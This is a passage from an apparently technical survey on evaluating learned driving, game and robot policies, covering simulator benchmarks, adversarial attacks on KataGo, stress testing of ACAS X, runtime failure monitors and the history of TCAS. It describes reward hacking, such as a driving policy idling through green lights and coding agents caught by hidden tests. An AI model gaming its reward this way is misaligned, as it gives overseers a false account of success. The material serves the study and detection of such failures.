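When the other cars began to react, the imitation planners lost 7 to 8.5 points, while CaRL and PDM-Closed lost less than one. This fits the theory, but the human's recorded path (last row) also lost 13 points, because the human had been responding to different traffic. An imitation planner may therefore lose points for driving much as a person would have in the original scene.

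CaRL also trained on something close to the test score. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{t,i} - c,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ drops below 1 for a minor offence such as speeding, and $c$ is a penalty for collisions and red lights. A collision also ends the run, so the car can't earn anything more. If a car covers 2% of the route while speeding, and the factor for speeding is 0.5, it earns 1 point instead of 2. PDM-Closed and CaRL both had a formula that resembled the test score, and the imitation planners had only human examples. Some of the gap between them probably reflects this.

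Driving policies trained on a reward tend to fail in their own way, by exploiting the reward. An earlier policy, Roach, was rewarded at every step for matching a target speed set by hand-written rules. At a red light the target was zero, so a stationary car received the full reward. In its simulator, CARLA, lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Jaeger and colleagues found that copies of the policy sometimes learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. CaRL's reward removes this loophole because it is based on route completion, which is capped at 100%, and waiting earns nothing.

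The researchers also tested a version of CaRL on a harder set of CARLA routes. It scored 64, compared with 62 for an imitation planner and 73 for a rule-based one. The rule-based planner had an unusual advantage because it could read the type of upcoming hazard from the simulator and apply a rule written for it. CaRL's two main faults were missing motorway exits and being rear-ended when another driver ran a red light. CARLA counts every rear-end collision against the driver under test, so the second fault is partly a result of the scoring.

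### Changing the other drivers

The cars in nuPlan's rule-driven traffic keep to the centre of their lanes and respond only to what is in front of them. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a learned traffic model to control the cars that interact most with the planner. Under this model, cars edge around obstacles, change lanes and give way at junctions. The researchers ran the same planners in both kinds of traffic, on randomly chosen scenes and on a set called Test14-hard.

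| Planner | Random scenes: rule-driven → learned traffic | Hard scenes: rule-driven → learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 72.4 → 70.8 | 62.3 → 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 → 90.6 | 75.2 → 67.3 |
| RasterModel (imitation) | 68.6 → 66.3 | 52.4 → 51.1 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 78.9 → 85.0 | 60.3 → 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 83.2 → 88.5 | 68.8 → 75.7 |

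Both rule-based planners lost points in the new traffic, while four of the five learned planners in the full comparison gained points. On the random scenes, PDM-Closed still came first, but its lead over Diffusion Planner shrank from about 8 points to 2. On the hard scenes, it went from 6 points ahead of Diffusion Planner to 8 points behind. The planners had not changed, so this reversal came from the behaviour of the other cars.

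Other researchers had chosen the hard scenes partly because PDM-Closed did badly on them, so its lower scores there are expected. But the scenes were the same in both kinds of traffic, so the selection alone can't explain the reversal.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the new traffic gives a fairer test. It is more lifelike by their measures, such as how closely cars approach one another, but it may favour imitation, just as rule-driven traffic may favour rules. The learned cars behave like recorded drivers, and the cars that interact least with the planner repeat the recording, so a planner that moves roughly as the original driver did will fit in well. The recorded human path's score rose from 75.9 to 94.3 on the random scenes, a larger gain than the imitation planners made.

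nuPlan-R didn't include a planner trained by reward. CaRL's strong results come from recorded and rule-driven traffic, and it may have learned habits that work only there.

### Sixteen textbook planners

In all the nuPlan tests, the planner is given the exact position of everything around it. A real planner has to rely on what the cameras and their software detect. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced only the planner in UniAD, a driving system that uses neural networks for everything from processing camera images to planning the path. The replacements were sixteen textbook robotics planners, each combining a method for finding a path with a method for deciding how to move along it. All received the same detected cars, forecasts and road outlines as UniAD's own planner, which was trained by imitation.

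The test ran in HUGSIM, which generates realistic camera images from reconstructed drives and adds extra cars. Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's planner, which scored 32.0 out of 100, and seven scored lower. The best of the sixteen scored 41.8. At least one learned system scored higher still on the same scenes, with 44.9, so the word "sometimes" in the title is accurate.

Because both planners had the same information, Look could separate some planning errors from perception errors. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route, so the information must have been good enough to avoid the crash. In another 131, both planners hit something, and the experiment can't show whether planning or perception was at fault.

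The textbook planner had its largest advantage over UniAD's planner when an obstacle stood still. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 such scenes. The textbook planner hit it in only 13, because it marks most stationary cars as blocked ground and searches for a way round. However, the textbook planner left the route more often on turns, where the predicted road outline often missed the correct branch. It also had no advantage against cars that steered towards it, since it relied on forecasts that didn't include the turn. UniAD's planner sometimes avoided these cars by driving faster and passing before they arrived.

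Scoring rules affected this ranking too. HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving on the wrong side of the road, while nuPlan does. The planner that scored highest on HUGSIM scored only 84.0 on nuPlan's ordinary scenes in rule-driven traffic. A simpler planner that kept to the mapped route scored 90.4, close to CaRL and PDM-Closed. On the hard nuPlan scenes, the simpler planner scored 79.3, ahead of PDM-Closed at 75.2.

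Look also reports an exception to learned planners' usual lead in open-loop tests. On the nuScenes dataset, a textbook planner came within 0.74 metres of the human driver's path on average, compared with 0.95 metres for UniAD, a learned planner. The textbook planner started from the car's measured speed and acceleration, which help a lot in predicting where a car will be in three seconds. Other learned planners with the same information did even better. An open-loop ranking can therefore depend as much on a planner's inputs as on its design.

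In the driving results, rule-based planners rarely drift off the road, but they get stuck when they lack a manoeuvre. Imitation planners can drift or collide once their own actions lead to situations unlike those in the recordings. Reward-trained planners recover well in the simulator where they were trained, and their worst behaviour comes from loopholes in the reward. The ranking of the three types is much less certain. It has changed with the traffic model, the choice of scenes and the scoring formula, and all of these results come from simulation.

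### An opponent who chooses the situation

An opponent can deliberately lead a policy into unfamiliar situations that it would otherwise reach only by accident. Suppose a game-playing policy blunders in one position in a million. That would hardly matter in ordinary games, but an opponent who can always force one of those positions will win every time. A low average error rate doesn't protect the policy, because the opponent can steer the game to the positions where it blunders.

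The best-known example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. KataGo learned largely by playing against itself, so it had practised in a vast number of positions that its own moves created. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat KataGo. This opponent can only make legal moves, like any other player, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can alter the pixels of a photograph.

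The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was not good at Go. Its most effective strategy was to let KataGo build a group of stones that looped around some of the adversary's stones, then surround the loop. In Go, a player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo played as if the loop were safe until it was too late to save it. Strong play rarely calls for such a loop, so self-play had probably given KataGo little practice with them.

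The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never played, so the weakness wasn't specific to one network's parameters. Human experts could learn the strategy and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help.

Wang and colleagues found that the basic weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had been trained on the attack. This defence resembles DAgger, which trains a driver on its own mistakes. Tseng and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and trained new adversaries against each.

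| Defence | Best new adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Add hand-built examples of the attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Train KataGo and its attackers in turn for several rounds | 81% |
| Train a new program with a different kind of network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

Some of the defended programs resisted the attacks they had trained against, but the new adversaries mostly found other versions of the same loop. DAgger succeeded in the kart game because the track stayed the same while the policy learned, but an attacker can keep looking for new positions after the defender's training has stopped.

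## How failures of policies are found before and during use

A tester could play ordinary games against a program like KataGo for years without meeting the position that defeats it. Suppose a policy fails on each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. It then gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below some limit, the tester needs so many clean runs that a policy at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

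$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a limit of one in a million, that means about three million runs without a single failure. At a minute per run, this takes nearly six years. If one run does fail, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total to make the same claim. (Nobody can try a new treatment policy on millions of patients, so medical researchers estimate its results from records of other doctors' decisions, which they call off-policy evaluation.)

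Testing a policy on many runs can still miss rare failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After 300,000 training runs, it fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester who ran it 100,000 times would have had a 40% chance of seeing no falls. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would have needed about 330,000 runs, more than the training itself took.

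Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict from its starting position whether a humanoid controlled by a learned policy would fall. The humanoid fell too rarely under the finished policy to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on falls under earlier, less capable versions. For each test run of the finished policy, they drew many random starting positions and used the one with the highest predicted risk. This typically found a fall within 33 runs. With a simulated car, it found a crash within about 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random testing. They acknowledge that the method is insufficient unless the finished policy fails in much the same ways as the earlier versions.

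### Estimating a failure rate from chosen tests

Deliberately choosing dangerous starts makes failures look more common than they are. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. If start $x$ occurs with probability $P(x)$ in use and $Q(x)$ in testing, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise.

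Suppose 1% of a car's trips are on ice, where it crashes once in 1,000 trips, and it never crashes elsewhere. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 trips, so 10,000 random trips would produce 0.1 crashes on average. If the tester puts half of the 10,000 trips on ice, about 5 will end in a crash. The tester then weights each crash by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which gives an estimated crash rate of 5 × 0.02 / 10,000, or one in 100,000.

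The estimate is right on average as long as the tester leaves out no dangerous situation. If the car also crashes in fog but the tester never runs it there, the estimate will miss those crashes. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when the number of tests from each start is proportional to the start's frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two starts are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, that one should get 10 times as many tests.

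### Adaptive stress testing

Many failures depend on what happens during a run as well as on how it starts. Adaptive stress testing looks for these by training a program to make trouble for the system under test. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes too close. The method works as follows:

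1. A simulator places the system and its surroundings in a starting state, such as two planes on converging courses.
2. The testing program picks a disturbance, which can be anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or a turn by one of the pilots.
3. The system under test responds as it normally would. The simulator works out the next state and how probable the disturbance was.
4. The testing program receives a reward, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until a failure occurs or time runs out.
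5. Over many runs, the program learns which disturbances earn the most reward, and it returns the best run it has found.

The reward for disturbance $x$ in state $s$ is

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a bonus for causing a failure, and $d$ is how far the run was from failing, such as the smallest distance between the two planes. The program uses $d$ to compare how close two harmless runs came to a collision. The logarithm penalises unlikely disturbances. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program earns the most reward by finding the most probable path to a failure.

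For example, a drone might crash after three moderate gusts, each with a probability of 0.2, or after two light gusts, each with a probability of 0.5, and a violent one with a probability of 0.01. The tester loses 4.8 points for the first sequence and 6.0 for the second, so it chooses the first, which is about three times as likely (0.008 against 0.0025).

The testing program is also a learned policy, so a badly chosen reward can teach it the wrong behavior. Suppose a calm flight loses 1 point for its disturbances and 2 for missing a crash by a distance of 2, so it scores −3. With no bonus for a crash, the three gusts that cause one score only −4.8, and the tester learns to avoid crashes. A bonus of 100 raises the gusts' score to 95.2, so the tester learns to cause crashes instead.

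Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches for failures of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, in encounters between two planes. Each search used 2,000 simulated runs. They counted a failure when the planes came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They found a failure in 18 of the searches, but none when they used random simulation for the same computing time. In several cases, the planes crossed in altitude after ACAS X issued its advice but before the pilots reacted, so the plane told to climb was by then below the other one. They also used a variant of the method to find encounters that ACAS X handled worse than its predecessor, TCAS, and others that it handled better.

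The search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters between three planes. In some of these failures, each plane received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up following the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

### What the simulator leaves out

The "most probable" failure is the most probable only in the simulator. Lee and colleagues assumed that pilots always obeyed the system's advice, responding to the initial advice after exactly five seconds. Their simulator also left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the system tells them to climb or descend. In some of the failures the search found, a pilot suddenly swerved towards the other plane, which would be even rarer with those alerts. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by bad readings.

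A search that finds no failure doesn't show that none exists. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the most probable failure gives an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. But the search can get stuck on a path that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Even a correct limit applies to each path separately, and a thousand less probable paths could together be more dangerous.

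Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three aims of testing: finding any failure, finding the most probable one, and estimating the probability of failure. An ordinary adversary, like the one that beat KataGo, is useful only for the first. In Go, any legal move is a valid test, but in traffic, an adversary without a penalty for unlikely behaviour would often produce crashes that no policy could avoid, such as an oncoming car swerving into the lane at the last moment. The stress tester's penalty makes the search less likely to return such cases, and importance sampling is the better choice for estimating the failure rate.

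### Comparing the reward with the true aim

Stress tests can miss reward hacking because they need a definition of failure, and hacked runs count as successes under the training reward. To detect it, the designer needs a separate measure of the true aim that is not used in training. For the boat that circled in the lagoon, this could be the share of races it finished. If the reward keeps rising during training while that share falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. Prasad and colleagues used a hidden test set in the same way on coding agents.

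Good measures of the true aim often take a lot of time or money, so designers may apply them only to a sample of runs. If a policy cheats in 1% of its runs, inspecting 300 random runs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

The comparison fails if the reward and the separate measure have the same flaw. Let $V$ be the true value of a run, $c$ an error that both measures share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ their separate errors. The gap between them is

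$$(V + c + e_1) - (V + c + e_2) = e_1 - e_2.$$

Comparing a policy's reward with a second measure of its performance does not reveal an error that both share, however large the error is. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, and the owner checks its work by looking at photographs of the floor. If the robot sweeps the dirt under a rug, both the reward and the owner's rating will be high. Weighing the dust it collected would expose the problem. If one language model supplies the reward and a closely related model checks the results, both may give high scores to the same confident but wrong answers.

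A separate measure becomes less independent if the designer uses it to choose between policies, so the final check needs fresh data. The comparison also does not reveal goal misgeneralisation unless the tester changes the situation, as researchers did in CoinRun by moving the coin.

With physical robots, the separate measure is often an observer's judgment of whether the robot succeeded, and observers can disagree. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, then put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two of the three observers called it a failure and the third called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down detailed criteria beforehand and having someone other than the author apply them.

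Even a careful test may not stay valid for long. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but after somebody reorganised the lab, it failed in all 8 runs from the same starting positions. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of 8 failures in 8 runs would have been about 1 in 4,400.

### Unusual situations and actual failures

A runtime monitor checks a policy while it runs and can catch some failures that testing missed. Most recent research on these monitors concerns robot arms whose policies were trained by imitation. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements.

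As with classifiers, an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a mistake, so an alarm that detects unfamiliar inputs can go off when the robot is working correctly. A robot trained only on small blocks, for example, may stack larger ones without trouble. The alarm can also miss failures in familiar situations, such as when the robot closes its gripper slightly too early on a block it has picked up many times.

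*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that combines two signals. One is the novelty of observations. To measure it, the researchers train a network on pictures from successful runs to copy the outputs of a second network, whose parameters are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on familiar pictures and less accurate on unfamiliar ones, so the difference between the two networks' outputs serves as a novelty score.

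FIPER measures the uncertainty of actions by sampling many possible movements from the policy for the same picture, sorting them into bins and computing their entropy. A simple measure of spread would be misleading when half the movements go left around an obstacle and half go right, because the two groups are far apart but both may be good plans. If each group falls into one bin, the entropy is only 1 bit, compared with 3 bits for movements scattered evenly over eight bins.

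FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short recent period and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks in simulation and on real robots, changing some of the objects or their positions. On average, both scores were higher for failures under ordinary conditions than for successes under altered ones. This may be because a run that begins normally can still reach an unfamiliar situation as the policy's errors accumulate.

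The monitor caught 91% of failures but also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. If a robot failed in 10% of its runs, 1,000 runs would produce 91 correct alarms and 315 false ones. With a stricter threshold for raising an alarm, false alarms fell to 16% of successful runs, but the monitor caught only 72% of failures. When the researchers used the original type of threshold and let either of two scores trigger the alarm, the monitor caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

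False alarms are a particular problem for monitors because a monitor checks the robot many times during a run. If each of 100 independent checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful runs would trigger at least one. Researchers therefore usually set the alarm threshold using scores from entire successful runs, often with the conformal method used for classifiers.

### Consistency and progress over time

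A monitor can also check whether a policy's successive plans agree. Many robot policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the beginning and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the next. If the old plan moves the arm left and the new one moves it right for the same moment, the policy may be failing. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), measures this disagreement with a score called STAC. A stuck robot's plans can still agree, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing.

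Other researchers have tested STAC without the progress check, with mixed results. They often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. In Römer and colleagues' tests, STAC scored 0.88 when a robot pushed a chair but 0.48 when it sorted blocks. A likely reason is that the sorting task allows several good plans, and a policy can look inconsistent when it chooses between them. Across the five tasks, STAC averaged 0.68 and FIPER averaged 0.78.

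Progress checks don't necessarily need a second large model. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate progress from the numbers the policy has already computed internally. They label each moment $t$ of a successful run of length $T$ with the share of time remaining, $1 - t/T$, and fit a linear formula, called a probe, that predicts this share from the policy's internal values. In use, the alarm score is

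$$\text{estimated share remaining} - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right),$$

where $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, the robot should have 40% of the task left at step 60. If the probe estimates 70%, the robot is 0.3 behind schedule. A slow but successful run could also trigger this alarm.

In simulation, the probe separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.909. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 64% of failures, on average 60% of the way through the run. It caught none in the first quarter of a run. A monitor that was also trained on failed runs caught 77%, but later on average.

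Results on a real robot varied widely between tasks. When the probe scored individual moments, its AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets and 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, far worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that beans can spill even when the robot's movements are ordinary, and that the spill may take up only a small part of the image. However, a probe trained on other tasks reached 0.84 on the same coffee-bean task. With only 20 runs per task, chance could account for much of the difference.

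### Predicting what an action will do

All of these signals come from the present or the past, so a robot may look fine at the moment it proposes a movement that will knock over a glass. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that predicts the result of a movement before the robot makes it.

ReAP trains a detector on pictures from successful and failed runs. The risk label stays at 0 during a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong. A second network takes the proposed movements and the detector's summary of the current picture, and predicts what the summary will be after those movements. The detector scores both the present and the predicted future, and either score can trigger an alarm.

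Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with FIPER on four simulated robot policies. In the table, alarm time is the fraction of a failed run that passed before the first alarm. A missed failure counts as 1.

| Policy | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Balanced accuracy: ReAP | Alarm time: FIPER | Alarm time: ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| π0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
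| π0.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

On three of the four policies, FIPER was about as accurate as ReAP or slightly more accurate, but ReAP warned much earlier. On three real tasks, ReAP averaged 0.80. ReAP seems to use the proposed movements, because its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the researchers replaced them with movements from another run of the same task.

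ReAP's main disadvantage is that it needs failed runs for training, which can be dangerous or expensive to collect. FIPER, Sentinel and the progress probes need only successful runs.

### Watching where the policy looks

In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) present a monitor of the same name that uses a policy's attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of the picture contributes to the policy's output. They first tested four policies on new instructions that combined known actions with objects in a simulated kitchen. They chose 90 of the 234 possible instructions so that every pair of elements appeared at least once, then removed three that the policies already knew. Of the remaining 87 instructions, 24 were feasible, and none of the policies completed any of them.

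In 43 of the 87 runs, OpenVLA instead carried out or attempted a task from its training, and in 13 runs it created a hazard that nobody had asked for, such as tipping over a wine bottle. Successful and failed runs in these tests often differed in where the policy's attention was focused, which a monitor might be able to use as a signal.

OGAM measures how much attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, on the strongest competing object, on everything else and on the robot's gripper. It compares how these shares change over time with how they changed in a successful reference run of the same task. Because a good run can be slower or faster than the reference, OGAM uses dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences by letting either one pause. It checks whether the run still resembles the reference so far, and whether the whole expected sequence has appeared. If either measure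 stays beyond its threshold for three seconds, OGAM stops the robot.

The researchers tested OGAM on 130 rewordings of ten familiar instructions, with a time limit of 20 seconds per run.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes wrongly stopped | Median time of correct stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
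| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

OGAM caught 87% to 100% of failures with 3% to 5% false stops. The 100% figure comes from only 11 failures, and a monitor that catches 76% of failures would still have a 5% chance of catching all 11. The test also suited OGAM's method because the objects stayed in the same places and only the wording changed, so many failures probably came from the policy turning to the wrong object, which is what OGAM measures. All the runs were in simulation, where the monitor could get the exact outline of each object.

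OGAM missed 12 of the 118 failures. In most of these, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it. Its attention looked much like it does in a successful run, so OGAM had little to detect. A gripper sensor might catch some of these failures by detecting that the gripper had closed on nothing.

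## Aircraft collision avoidance: rules, an optimised table and a neural network compared

Aircraft collision avoidance systems have used hand-written rules, a table of scores computed in advance and, experimentally, neural networks trained to reproduce such a table. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, uses hand-written rules and has been mandatory on large airliners in the United States since the end of 1993 and worldwide since 2003. Its intended successor, ACAS X, uses a table. Both systems instruct pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when other safeguards have failed to keep two planes apart.

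### How TCAS chooses an advisory

Every second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby planes, and their transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe the steps that follow:

1. Extend both planes' paths in straight lines at their current speeds.
2. If the planes will soon pass too close to each other, issue an advisory. This happens 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude.
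3. Predict the result of a climb and of a descent. Each prediction assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity until the plane is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. Choose the direction that gives more separation.
4. In that direction, choose the weakest manoeuvre that gives enough vertical separation, such as 400 feet.

In one example, a plane is descending at 1,000 feet a minute towards an intruder below it, and slowing the descent to 500 feet a minute is enough to keep them safely apart. If the intruder were 100 feet higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 feet higher, the advisory would be "climb". When both planes carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one plane goes up and the other goes down.

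If the pilot responds as assumed, after five seconds, a level plane gains about 460 feet in 25 seconds. If the pilot takes ten seconds to react, it gains only about 340, less than the required 400. Kuchar and Drumm report that only 13% of pilots' responses to climb advisories around Boston were as fast and as strong as TCAS assumed. Another 63% were in the right direction but slower or weaker, and 24% were in the wrong direction. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other plane and decided they didn't need to climb.

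TCAS nonetheless prevents most of the collisions it is meant to. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) that TCAS cuts the risk about 8-fold if one plane carries it, and about 62-fold if both do and their pilots follow its advice. In Kuchar and Drumm's simulations of European airspace, it cut the risk about 50-fold when both pilots obeyed, but only about 4-fold when one didn't respond.

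### Nuisance alerts and rule changes

Straight-line projection causes false alarms when a pilot is about to change course. Suppose a plane climbing at 2,000 feet a minute is about to level off 1,000 feet below another. If they are 30 seconds from passing, the projection puts them at the same altitude, so TCAS may issue an advisory although neither pilot has made a mistake.

TCAS also has no information about whether the pilots can see each other. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that 51% of the advisories recorded in the United States over several years involved planes separated vertically by 500 feet under visual rules. Another 12% occurred on approaches to parallel runways, where planes routinely fly side by side.

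An engineer could reduce these alerts by tightening the thresholds, but alerts would then come later, leaving less time for pilots who respond slowly. An advisory also changes the planes' paths, and so changes which rules apply a second later. Katz and colleagues explain that any change to the rules can have far-reaching effects on collision risk and alerts, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

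The history of TCAS supports this. Version 6.04, released in 1992, was meant to reduce nuisance alerts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then required version 6.04a, partly to correct a potential safety problem that Drumm (1996) reports in both 6.04 and an earlier version. Chludzinski (1999) reports that version 7 made more than 300 changes and that Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, tested them on about two million simulated encounters. Version 7 still had a serious fault in its rules for reversing an advisory.

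### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both planes carried TCAS. An air traffic controller had told the Russian crew to descend, and before he finished speaking, their TCAS issued a command to climb. The Russian crew followed the controller, and the DHL crew followed a TCAS command to descend, so both planes descended.

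If TCAS had reversed its advice, it would have instructed the Russian crew to descend, which they were already doing, and the DHL crew to climb. Kuchar and Drumm explain why it didn't. Only the plane with the lower identification number could start a reversal, and that was the Russian one. Its TCAS predicted the next few seconds as if the crew were obeying the climb advisory. Until almost the end, that prediction showed the planes missing each other, so the rules didn't trigger a reversal.

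A second rule would probably have prevented a reversal even if the DHL plane had had the lower number. It allowed reversals only when the planes were at least 100 feet apart vertically, to avoid reversals just as they crossed in altitude. The two planes stayed within 100 feet vertically throughout. As with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, the software followed its specification, but the specification relied on pilots behaving in a particular way.

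European researchers proposed checking whether the plane was following its advisory, and dropping the 100-foot rule. Lincoln Laboratory tested this change in simulated encounters where one pilot disobeyed the advisory. Among the encounters it affected, the change increased vertical separation in 92%, prevented a near collision in 22% and caused one in 2%. TCAS version 7.1 revised the reversal rules. It also addressed the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", to which some pilots responded by manoeuvring the wrong way (*Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, 2009).

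### How ACAS X computes its table

ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table that gives the expected penalty for each advisory in each situation. In the airliner version, a situation consists of the planes' relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous advisory. The designers specify the probability of each possible next situation, allowing for random accelerations and for pilots who react at different speeds. They also set a large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

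This is a Markov decision process, and a computer can solve it by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. The expected cost of advisory $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $P$ gives the probability of each next situation $s'$. The costs one second before a collision depend only on the final second, the costs two seconds before depend on those, and so on.

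Here is a made-up example in which a near collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 10.

| Situation | Expected cost without an advisory | Expected cost with a climb advisory | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes converging | 3% risk: 30 | 0.5% risk: 5 + 10 = 15 | climb |
| Planes separating | 0.8% risk: 8 | 0.2% risk: 2 + 10 = 12 | no advisory |

A second earlier, the two outcomes are equally likely, so waiting has an expected cost of (15 + 8)/2 = 11.5. If an immediate climb advisory would leave a 0.3% risk, its cost is 3 + 10 = 13, so the table delays the advisory. Waiting raises the risk of a near collision from 0.3% to 0.65% but avoids half of the advisories. The real table also delays some alerts when the planes are at nearly the same altitude, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

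Kochenderfer and colleagues report that an early version of the calculation covered up to 10 million situations, took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X receives imperfect sensor readings, so it averages the table's penalties over the situations the planes might be in and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

ACAS X uses an optimised policy, not a learned one. The computer calculates the best action from probabilities and costs that people have specified, without having to try actions out. For situations included in the model, this avoids the risk that training never reaches a dangerous one. A wrong cost or an unrealistic model can still produce bad advice. Katz and colleagues mention 15 months of tuning, some of it by hand. The designers also added costs outside the table for requirements that were hard to model, such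 as avoiding descents near the ground.

An early version of the ACAS X model didn't include approaches to parallel runways, and in tests of such approaches ACAS X issued 10,363 advisories, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. The omission is a bit like a missing rule, except that the table still returned an answer for every case.

### TCAS and ACAS X in simulation

Lee and colleagues reproduce FAA results for TCAS version 7.1 and a development version of ACAS Xa, the type of ACAS X for airliners. A near collision again means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

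| Measure | Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per 100,000 encounters | LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 20% |
| Near collisions per 100,000 encounters | SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 43.6 | 36.3 | 17% |
| Near collisions per 100,000 encounters | SA01 | 100,000 | 4,106 | 1,873 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | TRAMS | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
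| Alerts that required a manoeuvre, planes level and 500 feet apart | TRAMS | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
| Encounters in which planes crossed in altitude | TRAMS | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
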